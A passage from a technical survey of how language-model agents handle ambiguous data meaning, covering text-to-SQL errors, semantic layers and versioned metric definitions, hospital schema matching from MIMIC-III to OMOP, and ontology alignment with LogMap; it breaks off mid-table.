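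The standings column works if the query takes its highest value instead of its sum, but the question is still ambiguous when the database covers many seasons. Adding up `results.points` finds the driver with the most points in a career, while the highest value in the standings finds the driver with the most points in a single season, who could easily be someone else.

### The errors that remain when the SQL is good

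The racing question comes from an error analysis in Zhu and Choi (2026), *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*. They trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on carefully corrected examples. It correctly answered 93.0% and 94.2% of the questions in two corrected versions of a BIRD test set, close to the 93% reported for human experts.

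They attributed 20 of the 64 remaining failures to defects in the model's query and 44 (69%) to ambiguous questions, where the model used a reasonable reading that differed from the benchmark's. For the racing question, the benchmark used the race results and the model used the standings.

| What the question left open | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which column, table or value it refers to | 9 | Are "Fresno schools" in the city or the county? |
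| What the output should contain | 20 | Should a lap time be readable text or a number of milliseconds? |
| What to count or filter | 15 | Do "single-bonded molecules" have at least one single bond, or only single bonds? |

Only nine cases are like the two `points` columns, and many of the 20 output cases would hardly matter to a person reading the answer. The 64 failures come from just 43 distinct questions, because the two test versions overlap. Two of the researchers classified the failures themselves, and every case they called ambiguous makes their model look better.

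However, the 44 cases include only ambiguous questions on which the model and the benchmark disagreed. When the model silently guessed the benchmark's reading, its answer was marked correct. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that even an agent that could question the user raised, on average, only 2.6 of 3.6 known ambiguities per task.

In 12 of the 20 cases where the model itself was at fault, it misunderstood what a table held. One query calculated an average price per item by dividing the sum of the `Price` column by the number of items sold, although `Price` was already the price of one item. Another query was supposed to return schools, but the table also held other records and the query returned some of them. The users' questions were clear enough in these cases, and checking the data might have prevented the errors.

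### Testing a column against its data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-SQL*, built an agent that looks at the data before it writes the final query. It works in five steps:

1. It plans the calculation without using any table or column names, so that a similar-sounding name doesn't steer the plan.
2. It discards columns that are clearly irrelevant.
3. It guesses what role each remaining table plays in the answer.
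4. It tests each guess with a few small queries. These might list the values in a `status` column or check whether one row stands for an order or for a single item.
5. It chooses the columns, explores further if necessary, and writes the query.

An agent could test the two `points` columns this way by listing both for one driver in race order. The standings column would show 25, 43, 68, and each increase would equal that race's value in the other column. This is strong evidence that the standings column is a running total.

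Cao and colleagues measured the effect of exploration on 120 tasks from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark whose databases average more than 800 columns. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 57.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 50.8% to 67.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o, a weaker model, gained only five percentage points.

In these tests the agents already had the right tables and columns, so the gains came from using the columns correctly. In a separate test of finding them, the agent kept every column it needed for 77.5% of questions when it could query the data and 68.3% when it couldn't. On all 547 tasks, where the agent had to find the columns and use them correctly, it scored 53.0%.

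An agent can explore a database to learn what a column holds, but not to learn what the user wants. For example, an agent that has correctly identified which column holds the running total still doesn't know whether "most points" refers to a season or a career.

Queries with different meanings can also return the same result on the current data. In one of Zhu and Choi's examples, the correct query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. Each of that customer's orders contained one item, so both queries gave the same answer, and inspecting the orders would not have revealed the mistake. During training, an average of 32.8% of the queries rewarded for returning the right result were not equivalent to the reference query.

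### Putting definitions between the question and the tables

A semantic layer is a maintained set of business definitions that sits between a user's question and the database tables. In the racing example, someone would define a metric called `season_points` once, as the sum of `results.points` for a driver in a season. The model would then choose the metric and how to break it down, such as by driver, and ordinary software would write the SQL. Because the model would not write the sum itself, it could not add up the standings column by mistake.

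Giving the model the same definition as text is less reliable, because the model may not follow it. Zhu and Choi found that an earlier version of their model ignored the supplied knowledge in 8 of 33 failures. One question came with the rule that "sodium-free" means zero sodium, but the model counted recipes with a value below 5. It may have been following US food-labelling rules, which allow the term for less than 5 mg per serving.

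dbt Labs, a company that sells a semantic layer, compared the two approaches on an insurance database. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (2026), Ganz and Perigaud report the results for 11 questions, each asked 20 times:

| Questions | Semantic layer (both models) | Direct SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 within the layer's scope | 100% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
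| 3 outside it | 0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| All 11 | 72.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the 11 questions were outside the semantic layer's scope because they required combinations of tables that it couldn't express. The layer's overall lead therefore depends on the mix of questions. If five questions had been outside its scope and the success rates in each group had stayed the same, the layer would have scored 55% and Sonnet's direct SQL about 66%.

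dbt Labs then had a language model create three additional tables, with definitions, to cover the missing questions. The semantic layer's score rose to 98.2% with Sonnet and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. Direct SQL improved as well, to 90.0% and 84.1%, so much of the benefit came from organising the data more clearly, which helps with or without a semantic layer.

### An error message or a wrong number

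Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how each method fails. When direct SQL fails, it tends to return a plausible wrong answer, while the semantic layer returns an error message. They argue that this difference is decisive for a figure that goes to a board or an auditor.

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) provides further evidence from the same insurance database, where one table links people to policies and a code shows whether each person holds the policy, sold it or underwrote it. A query that leaves out the code can therefore return sales agents as customers. Ai's system adds the code automatically once the model has chosen a relationship such as "holds" or "sold".

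On 38 questions asked three times each, this system refused once and gave no wrong answers, while direct SQL gave 29. However, Ai developed the software while looking at the benchmark, and notes that the direct SQL model did not receive the definitions. The result supports using the definitions and software together, but it doesn't separate their effects.

The layer writes correct SQL for the metric it receives, but the model can still choose the wrong metric, so Ganz and Perigaud go too far when they write that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered only about 87% of the questions within the layer's scope, and that score doesn't show whether the other runs ended in errors or wrong numbers.

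A limited set of metrics may even lead a model to substitute an available metric for the one the user needs. If the layer offers season points but not career points, a model might return the best season when the user asked about careers. The models in SilentProbe made a similar substitution when they requested used cars because the documentation had no term for certified ones.

### Why definitions need dates and versions

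A definition can also become wrong when the company changes its policy. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, compare two ways to treat a refund. A company can subtract it from revenue in the month it pays the refund, or it can go back and correct the month of the sale. Suppose a customer spends €100 in January and gets €20 back in February:

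| Policy | January revenue | February revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the refund when the company pays it | €100 | −€20 |
| Correct the month of the sale | €80 | €0 |

If the company switches to the new policy, a saved query that subtracts only January's refunds will still run, and it will return the right figure for January until someone gets a refund in February for a January purchase.

Each definition therefore needs a version and an effective date. The old version remains valid for some purposes, such as giving an auditor last year's revenue under last year's policy. If an agent compares last year's revenue under the old policy with this year's under the new one, it may report a rise or fall caused only by the policy change.

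A request also needs a cutoff date for the information it uses. Under the new policy, January's revenue is €100 based on information available on January 31 and €80 based on information available at the end of February. Both figures are correct, but reports that use them will seem to contradict each other unless they state their cutoff dates.

Zhu and colleagues tested how such changes affect existing queries. They had two small models write queries for 24 metrics and then updated the documentation, in most cases changing the metric's definition. After the update, 42 of the 48 old queries did not match the current definition. That figure overstates the effect of the change, because 34 of the 48 had not matched the old definition either.

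In a larger follow-up test, 144 pairs of query and definition did not match, but 63 of them (44%) still gave the right figure on the current data, so checking a saved query against today's number would have missed them.

The researchers found 137 of the 144 by running the queries on eight small ledgers, chosen to include events on which the definitions give different results, such as a February refund for a January sale. This test follows the formal definition of non-equivalence, under which two queries are not equivalent if their results differ in some possible state of the database.

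Asking a language model to review the queries worked less well. In the first test, which used a simple prompt, one model rejected 29 of the 33 queries in which the researchers had found no fault, and another rejected 32. When given a better prompt and each query's result on current data, one of these models wrongly rejected only one query, but it caught 68 of 104 faulty ones.

### Inferring definitions or maintaining them

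Those who favour inference argue that the meaning is often in the data rather than the documentation. Cao and colleagues point out that company databases often have opaque column names, and that summaries written in advance rarely contain the evidence a particular question needs. Maintained definitions cover only what someone has thought to define. TextQL, which sells a competing product, objects that dbt's semantic layer is designed not to answer questions outside its scope.

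Bodo, the company behind the open-source query language PyDough, agrees with dbt that a bare schema is not enough, but argues that people don't have to write the missing definitions by hand (Muller-Molina, *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, 2026). Bodo's software calculates statistics for every column, such as its most common values, and a language model turns them into descriptions. The software does this once per database and reuses the results for every question. On dbt's 11 questions, the software was right in all 220 runs.

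The result is impressive, but it comes from a vendor and a small public test. Muller-Molina attributes most of this database's difficulty to connecting its tables correctly, which software can often work out from the data. The result is therefore weaker evidence about policies such as how to treat refunds.

Advocates of maintained definitions argue that a model should not have to rediscover what a company has already decided. Zhu and colleagues take this view when a trusted set of metrics fully covers the request. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026) report a score of 94.2% on the same 547 Spider tasks on which Cao and colleagues' agent scored 53.0%. Their agent had a curated semantic layer for each database, but it also used a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the layer may not account for the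 whole difference.

Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy depends on how well people maintain the layer, and that people who improve it against a benchmark may end up writing the expected answers into the descriptions. A company could make the same mistake by tuning its definitions to last quarter's questions.

Past queries are another source of meaning, because they show how analysts use the tables. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) describes a system that uses about 500,000 past queries to write SQL for 240 undocumented tables at Amazon. Two data engineers compared its SQL with that of a simpler search method on 35 test questions. They preferred the system's SQL in 70% of cases and the simpler method's in 10%.

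On a public benchmark, 95.7% of the system's queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% for the simpler method, but a query that runs can still be wrong. The benchmark had no past queries to learn from, so the system used descriptions generated from the benchmark's documentation instead. Past queries also preserve old mistakes and retired policies. If analysts had added up the standings column for years, an agent that learned from their queries would probably do the same.

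Inference makes the most sense for facts about the data, such as whether a column is a running total. But data cannot establish which refund policy the finance team wants to use this year, because the team has to decide that. A company could let a model draft the definitions, as dbt Labs did for its three missing questions, and have the finance team approve the ones that depend on policy. The team would then spend its time on the refund rule instead of describing hundreds of columns.

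## Schema matching: deciding whether two fields mean the same

Within one company, the finance team can decide what "revenue" means, but when data moves between organisations, no single team controls both definitions. Someone then has to work out whether a field in one database means the same as a field in the other. This task is called schema matching, and each claim that two fields mean the same is called a correspondence.

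Hospitals need schema matching when they pool records for research. Each hospital stores its records in its own way, and many convert them to a shared format called OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) so that researchers can run one analysis on all of them. According to *SCHEMORA* (Gungor, Paulsen and Kang, 2025), mapping a single dataset to such a standard often takes 40 to 80 hours of manual work, which is a good reason to give the job to an agent.

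Researchers often test automatic matching on MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified patient records from a Boston hospital. A domain expert matched its columns to OMOP by hand, and these matches serve as the answer key. Buss, Safari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models*, count 268 MIMIC-III columns, 203 OMOP columns and 155 matches between them.

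### Two times for one blood-pressure reading

MIMIC-III's table of bedside observations has two time columns. CHARTTIME records when staff made the observation, and STORETIME records when someone entered or validated it. *ConStruM* (Chen, Zhang and Jagadish, 2026) gives them as an example of fields that are easy to confuse by name.

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 14:00, gives a drug at 14:30 and enters the reading at 15:15. If an agent matches STORETIME to the target's field for the time of observation, the reading appears to come 45 minutes after the drug instead of 30 minutes before it. A researcher studying the drug would then mistake the reading for a result of the treatment. A validator would accept either time because both are valid timestamps.

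The same column name can also mean different things in different tables of one database. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) renamed MIMIC's columns for an experiment. CHARTTIME became OBSERVED_AT in the bedside table but COLLECTED_AT in the microbiology table, where staff collect a specimen and the laboratory reports on it later.

### What a matcher can use as evidence

Field names are the most obvious evidence, but a name can suggest more than one match. *Correspondences as Decisions* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer database with a column called `figo_grade` and a target schema that offers `tumor_grade` and `figo_stage`. Each candidate shares one word with the source, but they are not interchangeable, because a tumour's grade describes how abnormal its cells look and its stage describes how far it has spread.

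Data types rule out some candidates, since a date can't match a dose. They don't help with CHARTTIME and STORETIME, which both hold times.

Sample values help when the names are uninformative. In a test in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026), some tables had headers such as "Attribute_1", and GPT-5.2 used only the values to work out what the columns held. For instance, it could tell assets from revenue by the size of the numbers.

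Buss and colleagues compared the types of information they could give a model and found that written descriptions of the fields helped most. Sample values slightly reduced accuracy with a single prompt but helped when the researchers combined the answers to several prompts. The benefit of descriptions is plausible for hospital data, because a value such as 14:00 shows that a column holds a time but not what happened then.

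Neighbouring fields can help clarify an ambiguous description. The description of CHARTTIME says only when an observation "was made", which might also refer to when it was recorded. But the description of STORETIME shows that the database stores the time of entry separately, so CHARTTIME is very unlikely to mean the time of entry.

### How a forced assignment hides a near-tie

A matcher turns this evidence into a score for each pair of fields, usually between 0 and 1. The scores form a similarity matrix, with a row for each source field and a column for each target field. Here is a small one with invented scores:

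| | `observation_time` | `recorded_time` | `numeric_value` |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARTTIME | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| STORETIME | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| VALUENUM | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

A one-to-one assignment gives each source field a different target. Matchers commonly choose the assignment with the highest total score. Matching CHARTTIME to `observation_time`, STORETIME to `recorded_time` and VALUENUM to `numeric_value` scores 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.93 = 2.40. Swapping the targets of the two time fields scores 0.79 + 0.58 + 0.93 = 2.30, so the matcher returns the first assignment, which is correct.

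The matcher would have returned the same three pairs if CHARTTIME's second-best score had been 0.10 instead of 0.79. An agent that receives only the pairs can't tell that another candidate for CHARTTIME scored almost as high as the one chosen. If the agent loads the data, it settles the ambiguity without knowing it existed.

Changing a single score can also change the assignment for several fields. If STORETIME had scored 0.70 with `observation_time` instead of 0.58, the swapped assignment would have totalled 2.42, and the matcher would have matched both time fields incorrectly, even though CHARTTIME's scores were unchanged. Buss and colleagues also try stable matching, which never leaves two fields apart if both would score higher together than with their assigned partners. With the altered score, stable matching would disagree with the first method and still pair CHARTTIME with `observation_time`,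 because each is the other's best candidate.

Other selection rules can keep more than one candidate. Shraga and Gal (2021), in *PoWareMatch*, describe two common ones, where M is the score of a pair:

- Threshold: keep every pair with M ≥ ν.
- Max-delta: keep every pair with M ≥ (best score in the row) − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the max-delta rule keeps both candidates for CHARTTIME and one for each of the other two fields, so the near-tie is visible. A threshold of 0.75 also keeps both CHARTTIME candidates but leaves STORETIME without a match. Raising the threshold to 0.80 hides the near-tie again.

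A one-to-one rule may not suit the data. *Knowledge Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Schema Matching* (Ma, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital system with one column for the attending doctor and another for the doctor in the diagnosis table. Both correspond to OMOP's `provider_id`, so a one-to-one assignment would have to drop one or match it to the wrong field.

### Precision, recall and F1

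Researchers usually score a matcher against the answer key with three measures:

- Precision = correct pairs returned / all pairs returned
- Recall = correct pairs returned / all pairs in the answer key
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answer key has 12 pairs and a matcher returns 10, of which 9 are correct, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82.

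These measures penalise a matcher for returning both candidates in a near-tie. In the example matrix, the max-delta rule returns four pairs, three of them correct, for an F1 of 0.86. The forced assignment scores 1.00 because its guess about CHARTTIME happened to be right.

A matcher tuned for F1 will also include some pairs that are more likely wrong than right. Shraga and Gal prove that adding a pair does not lower the expected F1 as long as the pair's probability of being correct is at least half the current F1. For the matcher with an F1 of 0.82, the threshold is 0.41. Including such pairs may be fine in a list that a person will check, but not when an agent will load the data straight away.

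### From a correspondence to a full mapping

Even correct correspondences between fields aren't enough to convert the data. Buss and colleagues call a set of correspondences an alignment and distinguish it from a mapping, which is a set of rules for producing the target's rows. In their example, one rule selects clinical trials after 1990, translates each drug's generic name into its brand name, builds a date from three separate columns and links each trial to its drug. The correspondences contain neither the cutoff year nor the link. Without the link, the new database would list drugs and trials but not which trial tested which drug.

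A hospital's mapping needs similar details:

| What the mapping must specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Is a body temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit? |
| Time zone | Is 14:00 the local time or UTC, which would be 9:00 or 10:00 in Boston? |
| Condition | Should the target include laboratory results that nobody has validated yet? |
| Aggregation | Does the target need every reading or the highest of the day? |

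Steiner and Bizer found a unit error of this kind in their music data. The duration columns matched, but the conversion software left a value of 2000 unchanged. An album that lasts 2,000 minutes is implausible, so the value was probably in seconds and should have been divided by 60, giving about 33 minutes.

According to *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026), each institution typically has to write and maintain its own software for converting records to OMOP, which can lead to inconsistent interpretations. Two hospitals could match every field the same way and still load data that isn't comparable.

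Written instructions help agents with this work too. In *M4Bench* (2026), agents calculate clinical values from MIMIC, such as a liver-disease score for a patient's first 24 hours. With a written procedure, GPT-5.5 scored higher on 24 of 28 tasks and GPT-5.4 Mini on 26.

### Perfect on company data, much weaker on hospital data

In March 2026, Steiner and Bizer reported that GPT-5.2 found all 67 correspondences in three case studies on video games, companies and music. Each case had three source tables of 5 to 10 columns and one small target schema. The prompt gave the name, type and description of every target field and sample rows from the source, and the model could answer that a column had no match. Graduate students who did the matching by hand also found all 67. A program that compared only names had an average F1 of 0.32.

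The same model did less well without documentation. In *SINT-Flow* (July 2026), Korini and Bizer gave GPT-5.2 only column headers and values from 93 tables, and it had to devise the shared target schema as well as match columns to it. Its matching F1 was 84% after it rechecked doubtful matches, a step that raised the F1 by at least 10%.

Results on MIMIC and OMOP are much weaker. *LLMATCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a larger version of the benchmark, with 324 source columns, 432 target columns and some fields that match several others. Its method, running on GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 of 0.33 on this benchmark, compared with 0.83 to 0.97 on four simple tasks that each matched one table to another.

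| Study | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and Bizer, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Small tables, described target fields | 67 of 67 found |
| *SINT-Flow*, July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 93 tables, no documentation | F1 of 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | MIMIC to OMOP | 61% correct |
| Gungor and colleagues, July 2025 | GPT-4.1 | MIMIC to OMOP | 54% correct |
| Buss and colleagues, May 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | MIMIC to OMOP | F1 of 0.64 |
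| Wang and colleagues, July 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | MIMIC to OMOP, larger version | F1 of 0.33 |

The percentages and F1 scores measure different things, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Still, the gap between the first row and the hospital rows is too large to come from the choice of measure.

Part of the difference probably comes from the models, since no study in the table tested GPT-5.2 on the hospital task. Language models have already improved the results a great deal. When Buss and colleagues ran COMA, a rule-based matcher from 2002, on MIMIC, it had an F1 of 0.10 to 0.16.

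The tasks also differ in how many plausible candidates a field has. A company's name, founding year and revenue are hard to confuse. OMOP repeats columns such as `person_id` and `visit_occurrence_id` in many tables, and Gungor and colleagues list cases where the model chose the right column name but the wrong table. Some of these errors may do little harm, because both columns hold the same identifier. Wang and colleagues count such answers as correct when a formal key links the two columns.

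Other errors on that list change the meaning. MIMIC records when a patient transferred from one hospital service to another, and the model matched that time to the end of a stay instead of the start. The transfer ends one stay and begins the next, so both readings are reasonable, but choosing the end attaches the time to the wrong stay.

A newer model doesn't help if the text it is given fits several fields equally well. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 415 matches between different years of two long-running American household surveys, deliberately choosing fields with near-duplicates. Given only each field's own text, the model was right 51.6% of the time. In one of the surveys, 194 of the 225 correct targets had exactly the same description as another target field, so the descriptions alone could not tell them apart. When the researchers added selected information about the surrounding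 questions and about how similar fields differed, accuracy rose to 95.4%.

A model can be perfect on one task and mediocre on another because it does well when the documentation distinguishes each field from its neighbours, and poorly when that information is missing or lies elsewhere in the schema. Including whole schemas in the prompt is not the best remedy. GPT-5.4 scored 84.3% on the surveys with both complete schemas in the prompt. GPT-4.1 was right only 23.5% of the time when Gungor and colleagues gave it the whole OMOP schema, less than half its score with a preselected list of candidates.

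On MIMIC, though, extra context raised GPT-4.1's score only from 95 to 96 of 155, so most of the remaining errors must have another cause.

The MIMIC scores may overstate how well a matcher would do at a hospital with a private schema. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) reports that many language models have memorised the column names of MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, the F1 score of a system that checks clinical notes against MIMIC-III tables fell from 74.4 to 69.7 when the researchers renamed the tables and columns. Neither study tested schema matching, but a matcher could benefit from memorised names in the same way.

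### Fields with no match

In this benchmark, MIMIC has 268 source columns and 155 matches with OMOP. Gungor and colleagues describe the matches as one-to-one, so about 113 columns (42%) have no counterpart in OMOP, and the expert labelled these "NA".

Chen and colleagues score only the 155 columns that have a counterpart, and the model must name a target for each. Their 61% therefore doesn't show what a matcher would do with the other 113 columns, which have no counterpart. If a matcher got all 155 right but also had to name a target for every other column, its precision would be 155/268, or 0.58. An agent that converts a whole database has to handle all 268 columns, so it needs to be able to answer "no match".

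Steiner and Bizer offered that answer in the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues built a system, JevNexus, whose scores allow for it. Some methods make a field's scores add up to 1, so one candidate can look good just because the others are worse. JevNexus scores each pair separately, so several candidates can score high, or none.

JevNexus also checks for near-ties. It scores candidates by combining a language model's judgement with a simpler comparison of names and values. If the two methods favour different candidates and the top combined scores are close, a model compares the leading candidates side by side. This happened for 5.7% of columns across 561 test cases. Comparing candidates this way for every column made the results worse.

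An agent could use the same test to decide which fields to send to a person. At that rate, a reviewer would see about 15 of MIMIC's 268 columns, though a hospital schema probably has more near-ties than the average test case. The test would miss any field where both methods favour the same wrong candidate, which might happen when a field's name is misleading.

### Ranked candidates and the people who review them

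A matcher can also return a ranked list of fields for a person to choose from. In Gungor and colleagues' test, the correct OMOP field was first on the list 54% of the time and among the top five 80% of the time. A reviewer who always recognised the right field among the top five could therefore correct about a quarter of all the matches. For the remaining 20%, the reviewer would have to notice that the right field was missing and search the schema.

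Buss and colleagues expect people to verify the model's output because it doesn't reflect business rules missing from the schema. They generally favour recall over precision in the candidates shown to reviewers, since rejecting a wrong match usually takes less effort than finding the right one unaided.

But reviewers do not reliably identify the correct matches either. Shraga and Gal studied more than 200 people matching schemas and found that participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. *LOUC* (2023) also questions whether people, especially non-experts, generally match schemas better than algorithms do.

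Shraga and Gal describe three biases from earlier psychological research:

- The longer people search for a match, the less confidence they require before accepting one.
- People tend to be more confident in an answer that many others also give.
- People who use an algorithm's suggestions may do so to save effort, and may think less about the task than people who work without them.

The evidence for the last one is weaker, and Shraga and Gal left it out of their model because it predicted little in their experiments. In the earlier research, agreement between people correlated strongly with correctness, so a second reviewer is often worth having. But that correlation is an average over many fields, and a misleading label can lead every reviewer to the same wrong answer, as it did with Citibank's three.

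A reviewer needs to see the evidence for a proposed match as well as its score. For CHARTTIME, the agent could show both candidates, the description of STORETIME and a few rows with both times filled in. If STORETIME is almost always later, often by an hour or more, the reviewer has good evidence that it is the time of entry, regardless of the field names.

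## Ontology alignment: using logic to find a wrong match

A reviewer who compares rows of data can often tell two similar fields apart. If both systems define how their concepts relate, a program can sometimes prove that a match is wrong without looking at any data.

An ontology is a set of concepts with stated logical relations between them. It might include the rule that every savings account is a financial product, or that nothing is both a person and a building. The things a concept applies to are its members. Developers usually write ontologies in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from the statements. Ontology alignment means looking for correspondences between the concepts of two ontologies.

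### An account that can't exist

Suppose a bank connects its sales system to its product catalogue. In the sales system, an "Account" is a company that buys from the bank. In the catalogue, an "Account" is something the bank sells, such as a current account. Both systems also have a concept called "Customer". A matcher that compares names proposes two correspondences, so the merged ontology contains these statements:

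1. Every sales Account is a sales Customer.
2. Every catalogue Account is a financial product.
3. No catalogue Customer is a financial product.
4. Sales Customer and catalogue Customer mean the same (proposed).
5. Sales Account and catalogue Account mean the same (proposed).

Every sales Account is a catalogue Customer by statements 1 and 4, and a financial product by statements 5 and 2. Statement 3 is a disjointness statement, meaning that two concepts share no members. It rules out anything that is both a catalogue Customer and a financial product, so no sales Account or catalogue Account can exist. Logicians call a concept that can't have members unsatisfiable, and an alignment that creates one incoherent.

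The contradiction doesn't show which match is wrong, because removing either 4 or 5 would resolve it. A person can see that 5 is the mistake, but software needs other evidence to choose. If nobody ran the check, an agent asked to close dormant accounts might delete customers from the sales system.

### How LogMap finds and repairs a conflict

LogMap is an open-source matcher that does this kind of reasoning on ontologies with tens of thousands of concepts. Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau (2011), in *LogMap*, describe its steps:

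1. It indexes the words in each concept's names and synonyms, and proposes a correspondence where two entries are identical.
2. It compares the neighbours of the two concepts in their hierarchies. The fewer neighbours match, the less confidence it assigns to the correspondence.
3. It merges the ontologies and looks for concepts that can no longer have members.
4. For each such concept, it finds the smallest sets of correspondences whose removal would fix the problem, and removes the set with the lowest confidence.
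5. It looks for more correspondences among the neighbours of the ones it has, and repeats the check until it finds no more.

LogMap treats "A means the same as B" as two statements, "every A is a B" and "every B is an A". It can therefore weaken a correspondence by removing only one of them.

The paper has a real example similar to the bank's "Account". In FMA, an anatomy ontology, "Secretion" is a bodily substance, and smegma is one example. In NCI, the US National Cancer Institute's ontology, "Cellular Secretion" is a process. NCI also lists smegma, but as part of anatomy, and it defines anatomy and biological processes as disjoint. If a matcher equates the two secretion concepts and also the two smegma concepts, smegma has to be both a substance and a process. Removing either match would fix this, so LogMap uses its confidence values to choose which one to remove.

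Human-curated matches cause such conflicts too. A large medical reference work contained 3,024 matches between FMA and NCI, which together made 655 concepts unsatisfiable. LogMap kept 96% of the matches, and a slower, more thorough reasoner then found only one unsatisfiable concept that LogMap had missed. Some of the removed matches may have been correct, because the two ontologies may describe the world in conflicting ways.

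A matcher can score well without producing a coherent alignment. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly comparison of matchers. A system called Matcha had the highest F1 for matching mouse anatomy to human anatomy, 0.94 against LogMap's 0.88, but only LogMap and its variants produced coherent alignments. On 21 tasks about organising conferences, a matcher called ALIN had an F1 of 0.65 against LogMap's 0.64, but seven of ALIN's alignments were incoherent and none of LogMap's were.

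### The same error without the disjointness statement

Without statement 3 in the bank example, the reasoner concludes that every Account is both a customer and a financial product, and nothing contradicts this. Many concepts overlap, since a customer can also be an employee, and a reasoner treats anything unstated as unknown rather than false. No concept becomes unsatisfiable, so the reasoner does not detect the wrong match.

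In practice, the check depends heavily on disjointness statements. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) analysed the alignments that matchers produced for OAEI's large biomedical ontologies and found that disjointness caused most of the incoherence.

Some important ontologies have no disjointness statements. In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, Rovai (2026) found that the Information Exchange Standard (IES), which UK defence and security systems use to share data, has 511 concepts but no disjointness statements. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a general ontology used in US and NATO defence data, has only 35 concepts but 19 disjointness statements.

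One ontology's statements can be enough to expose a bad match. BFO separates things that persist, such as a vehicle, from things that unfold over time, such as a journey. IES treats an object as everything that happens to it from beginning to end, so an IES "Entity" belongs with the things that unfold over time. Its obvious match, BFO's "material entity", belongs with the things that persist. When Rovai tried that match, 101 IES concepts became unsatisfiable. Matching "Entity" to BFO's "history" caused no such problem.

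Rovai also uses a second check, called conservativity, that doesn't need disjointness. It checks whether merging the ontologies creates new conclusions about how the concepts within one of them relate. In the bank example without statement 3, the merged ontology implies that every catalogue Account is a catalogue Customer. The catalogue alone doesn't imply this, so the check flags it. A flag is weaker evidence of a wrong match than a contradiction, because the new conclusion might be true but missing from the catalogue. If the catalogue had no Customer concept, neither check would find the error.

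### Asking a language model about uncertain matches

LogMap can refer uncertain correspondences to an outside expert. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in that role on nine matching tasks, eight from large medical ontologies and one from mouse and human anatomy. Across these tasks, LogMap marked 9,279 candidates as uncertain, and about half of them were correct.

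For each candidate, the model received the two names and a broader category for each. Some versions of the prompt also included synonyms. The model had to answer true or false to questions such as whether "alveolus epithelium", a kind of lung epithelium, meant the same as "Alveolar_Epithelium", a kind of epithelium.

The best combination was Gemini 2.5 Flash with synonyms in the prompt:

| Average over nine tasks | LogMap alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
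|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted | 85% | 82% |
| Wrong candidates rejected | 24% | 73% |
| Youden's index | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Youden's index is the sum of the first two rows minus 1, so it is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect answers. The model's index ranged from 0.82 on one pair of disease ontologies to 0.33 on a pair where the model rejected more than half of the correct candidates.

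The effect on the complete alignments was modest because LogMap decided most matches without help. Average precision rose from 0.81 to 0.85, recall fell from 0.69 to 0.68, and F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.749. F1 fell slightly on two of the nine tasks.

Lushnei and colleagues also compared the model with simulated experts that give wrong answers at a fixed rate. LogMap did about as well with the model as with an expert who is wrong 20% of the time. It did significantly better with an expert who is wrong 10% of the time and worse with one who is wrong 30% of the time. This fits the table, because an expert with error rate e has a Youden's index of 1 − 2e, so an index of 0.55 corresponds to an error rate of 22.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, so current ones may well do better.

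The simulated experts make mistakes at random, which Lushnei and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Real mistakes tend to cluster where names are misleading. For example, an "Event" in IES has a duration and participants, but an "event" in HQDM, another ontology that Rovai studied, is an instant with no participants. The IES concept corresponds to HQDM's "activity". LogMap wrongly matched the two events, and both language models that Rovai tested accepted the match.

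A third ontology can sometimes settle a doubtful match better than a language model can. In OAEI's 2025 biomedical track, LogMap with Gemini came second out of ten systems. Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) point out in *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* that first place went to LogMapBio, which uses no language model. LogMapBio searches a public library of biomedical ontologies for one that can bridge the two it has to match.

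### When questions make the alignment worse

OAEI also tests matchers with simulated experts. On the task of matching mouse and human anatomy, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Expert's error rate | LogMap | ALIN |
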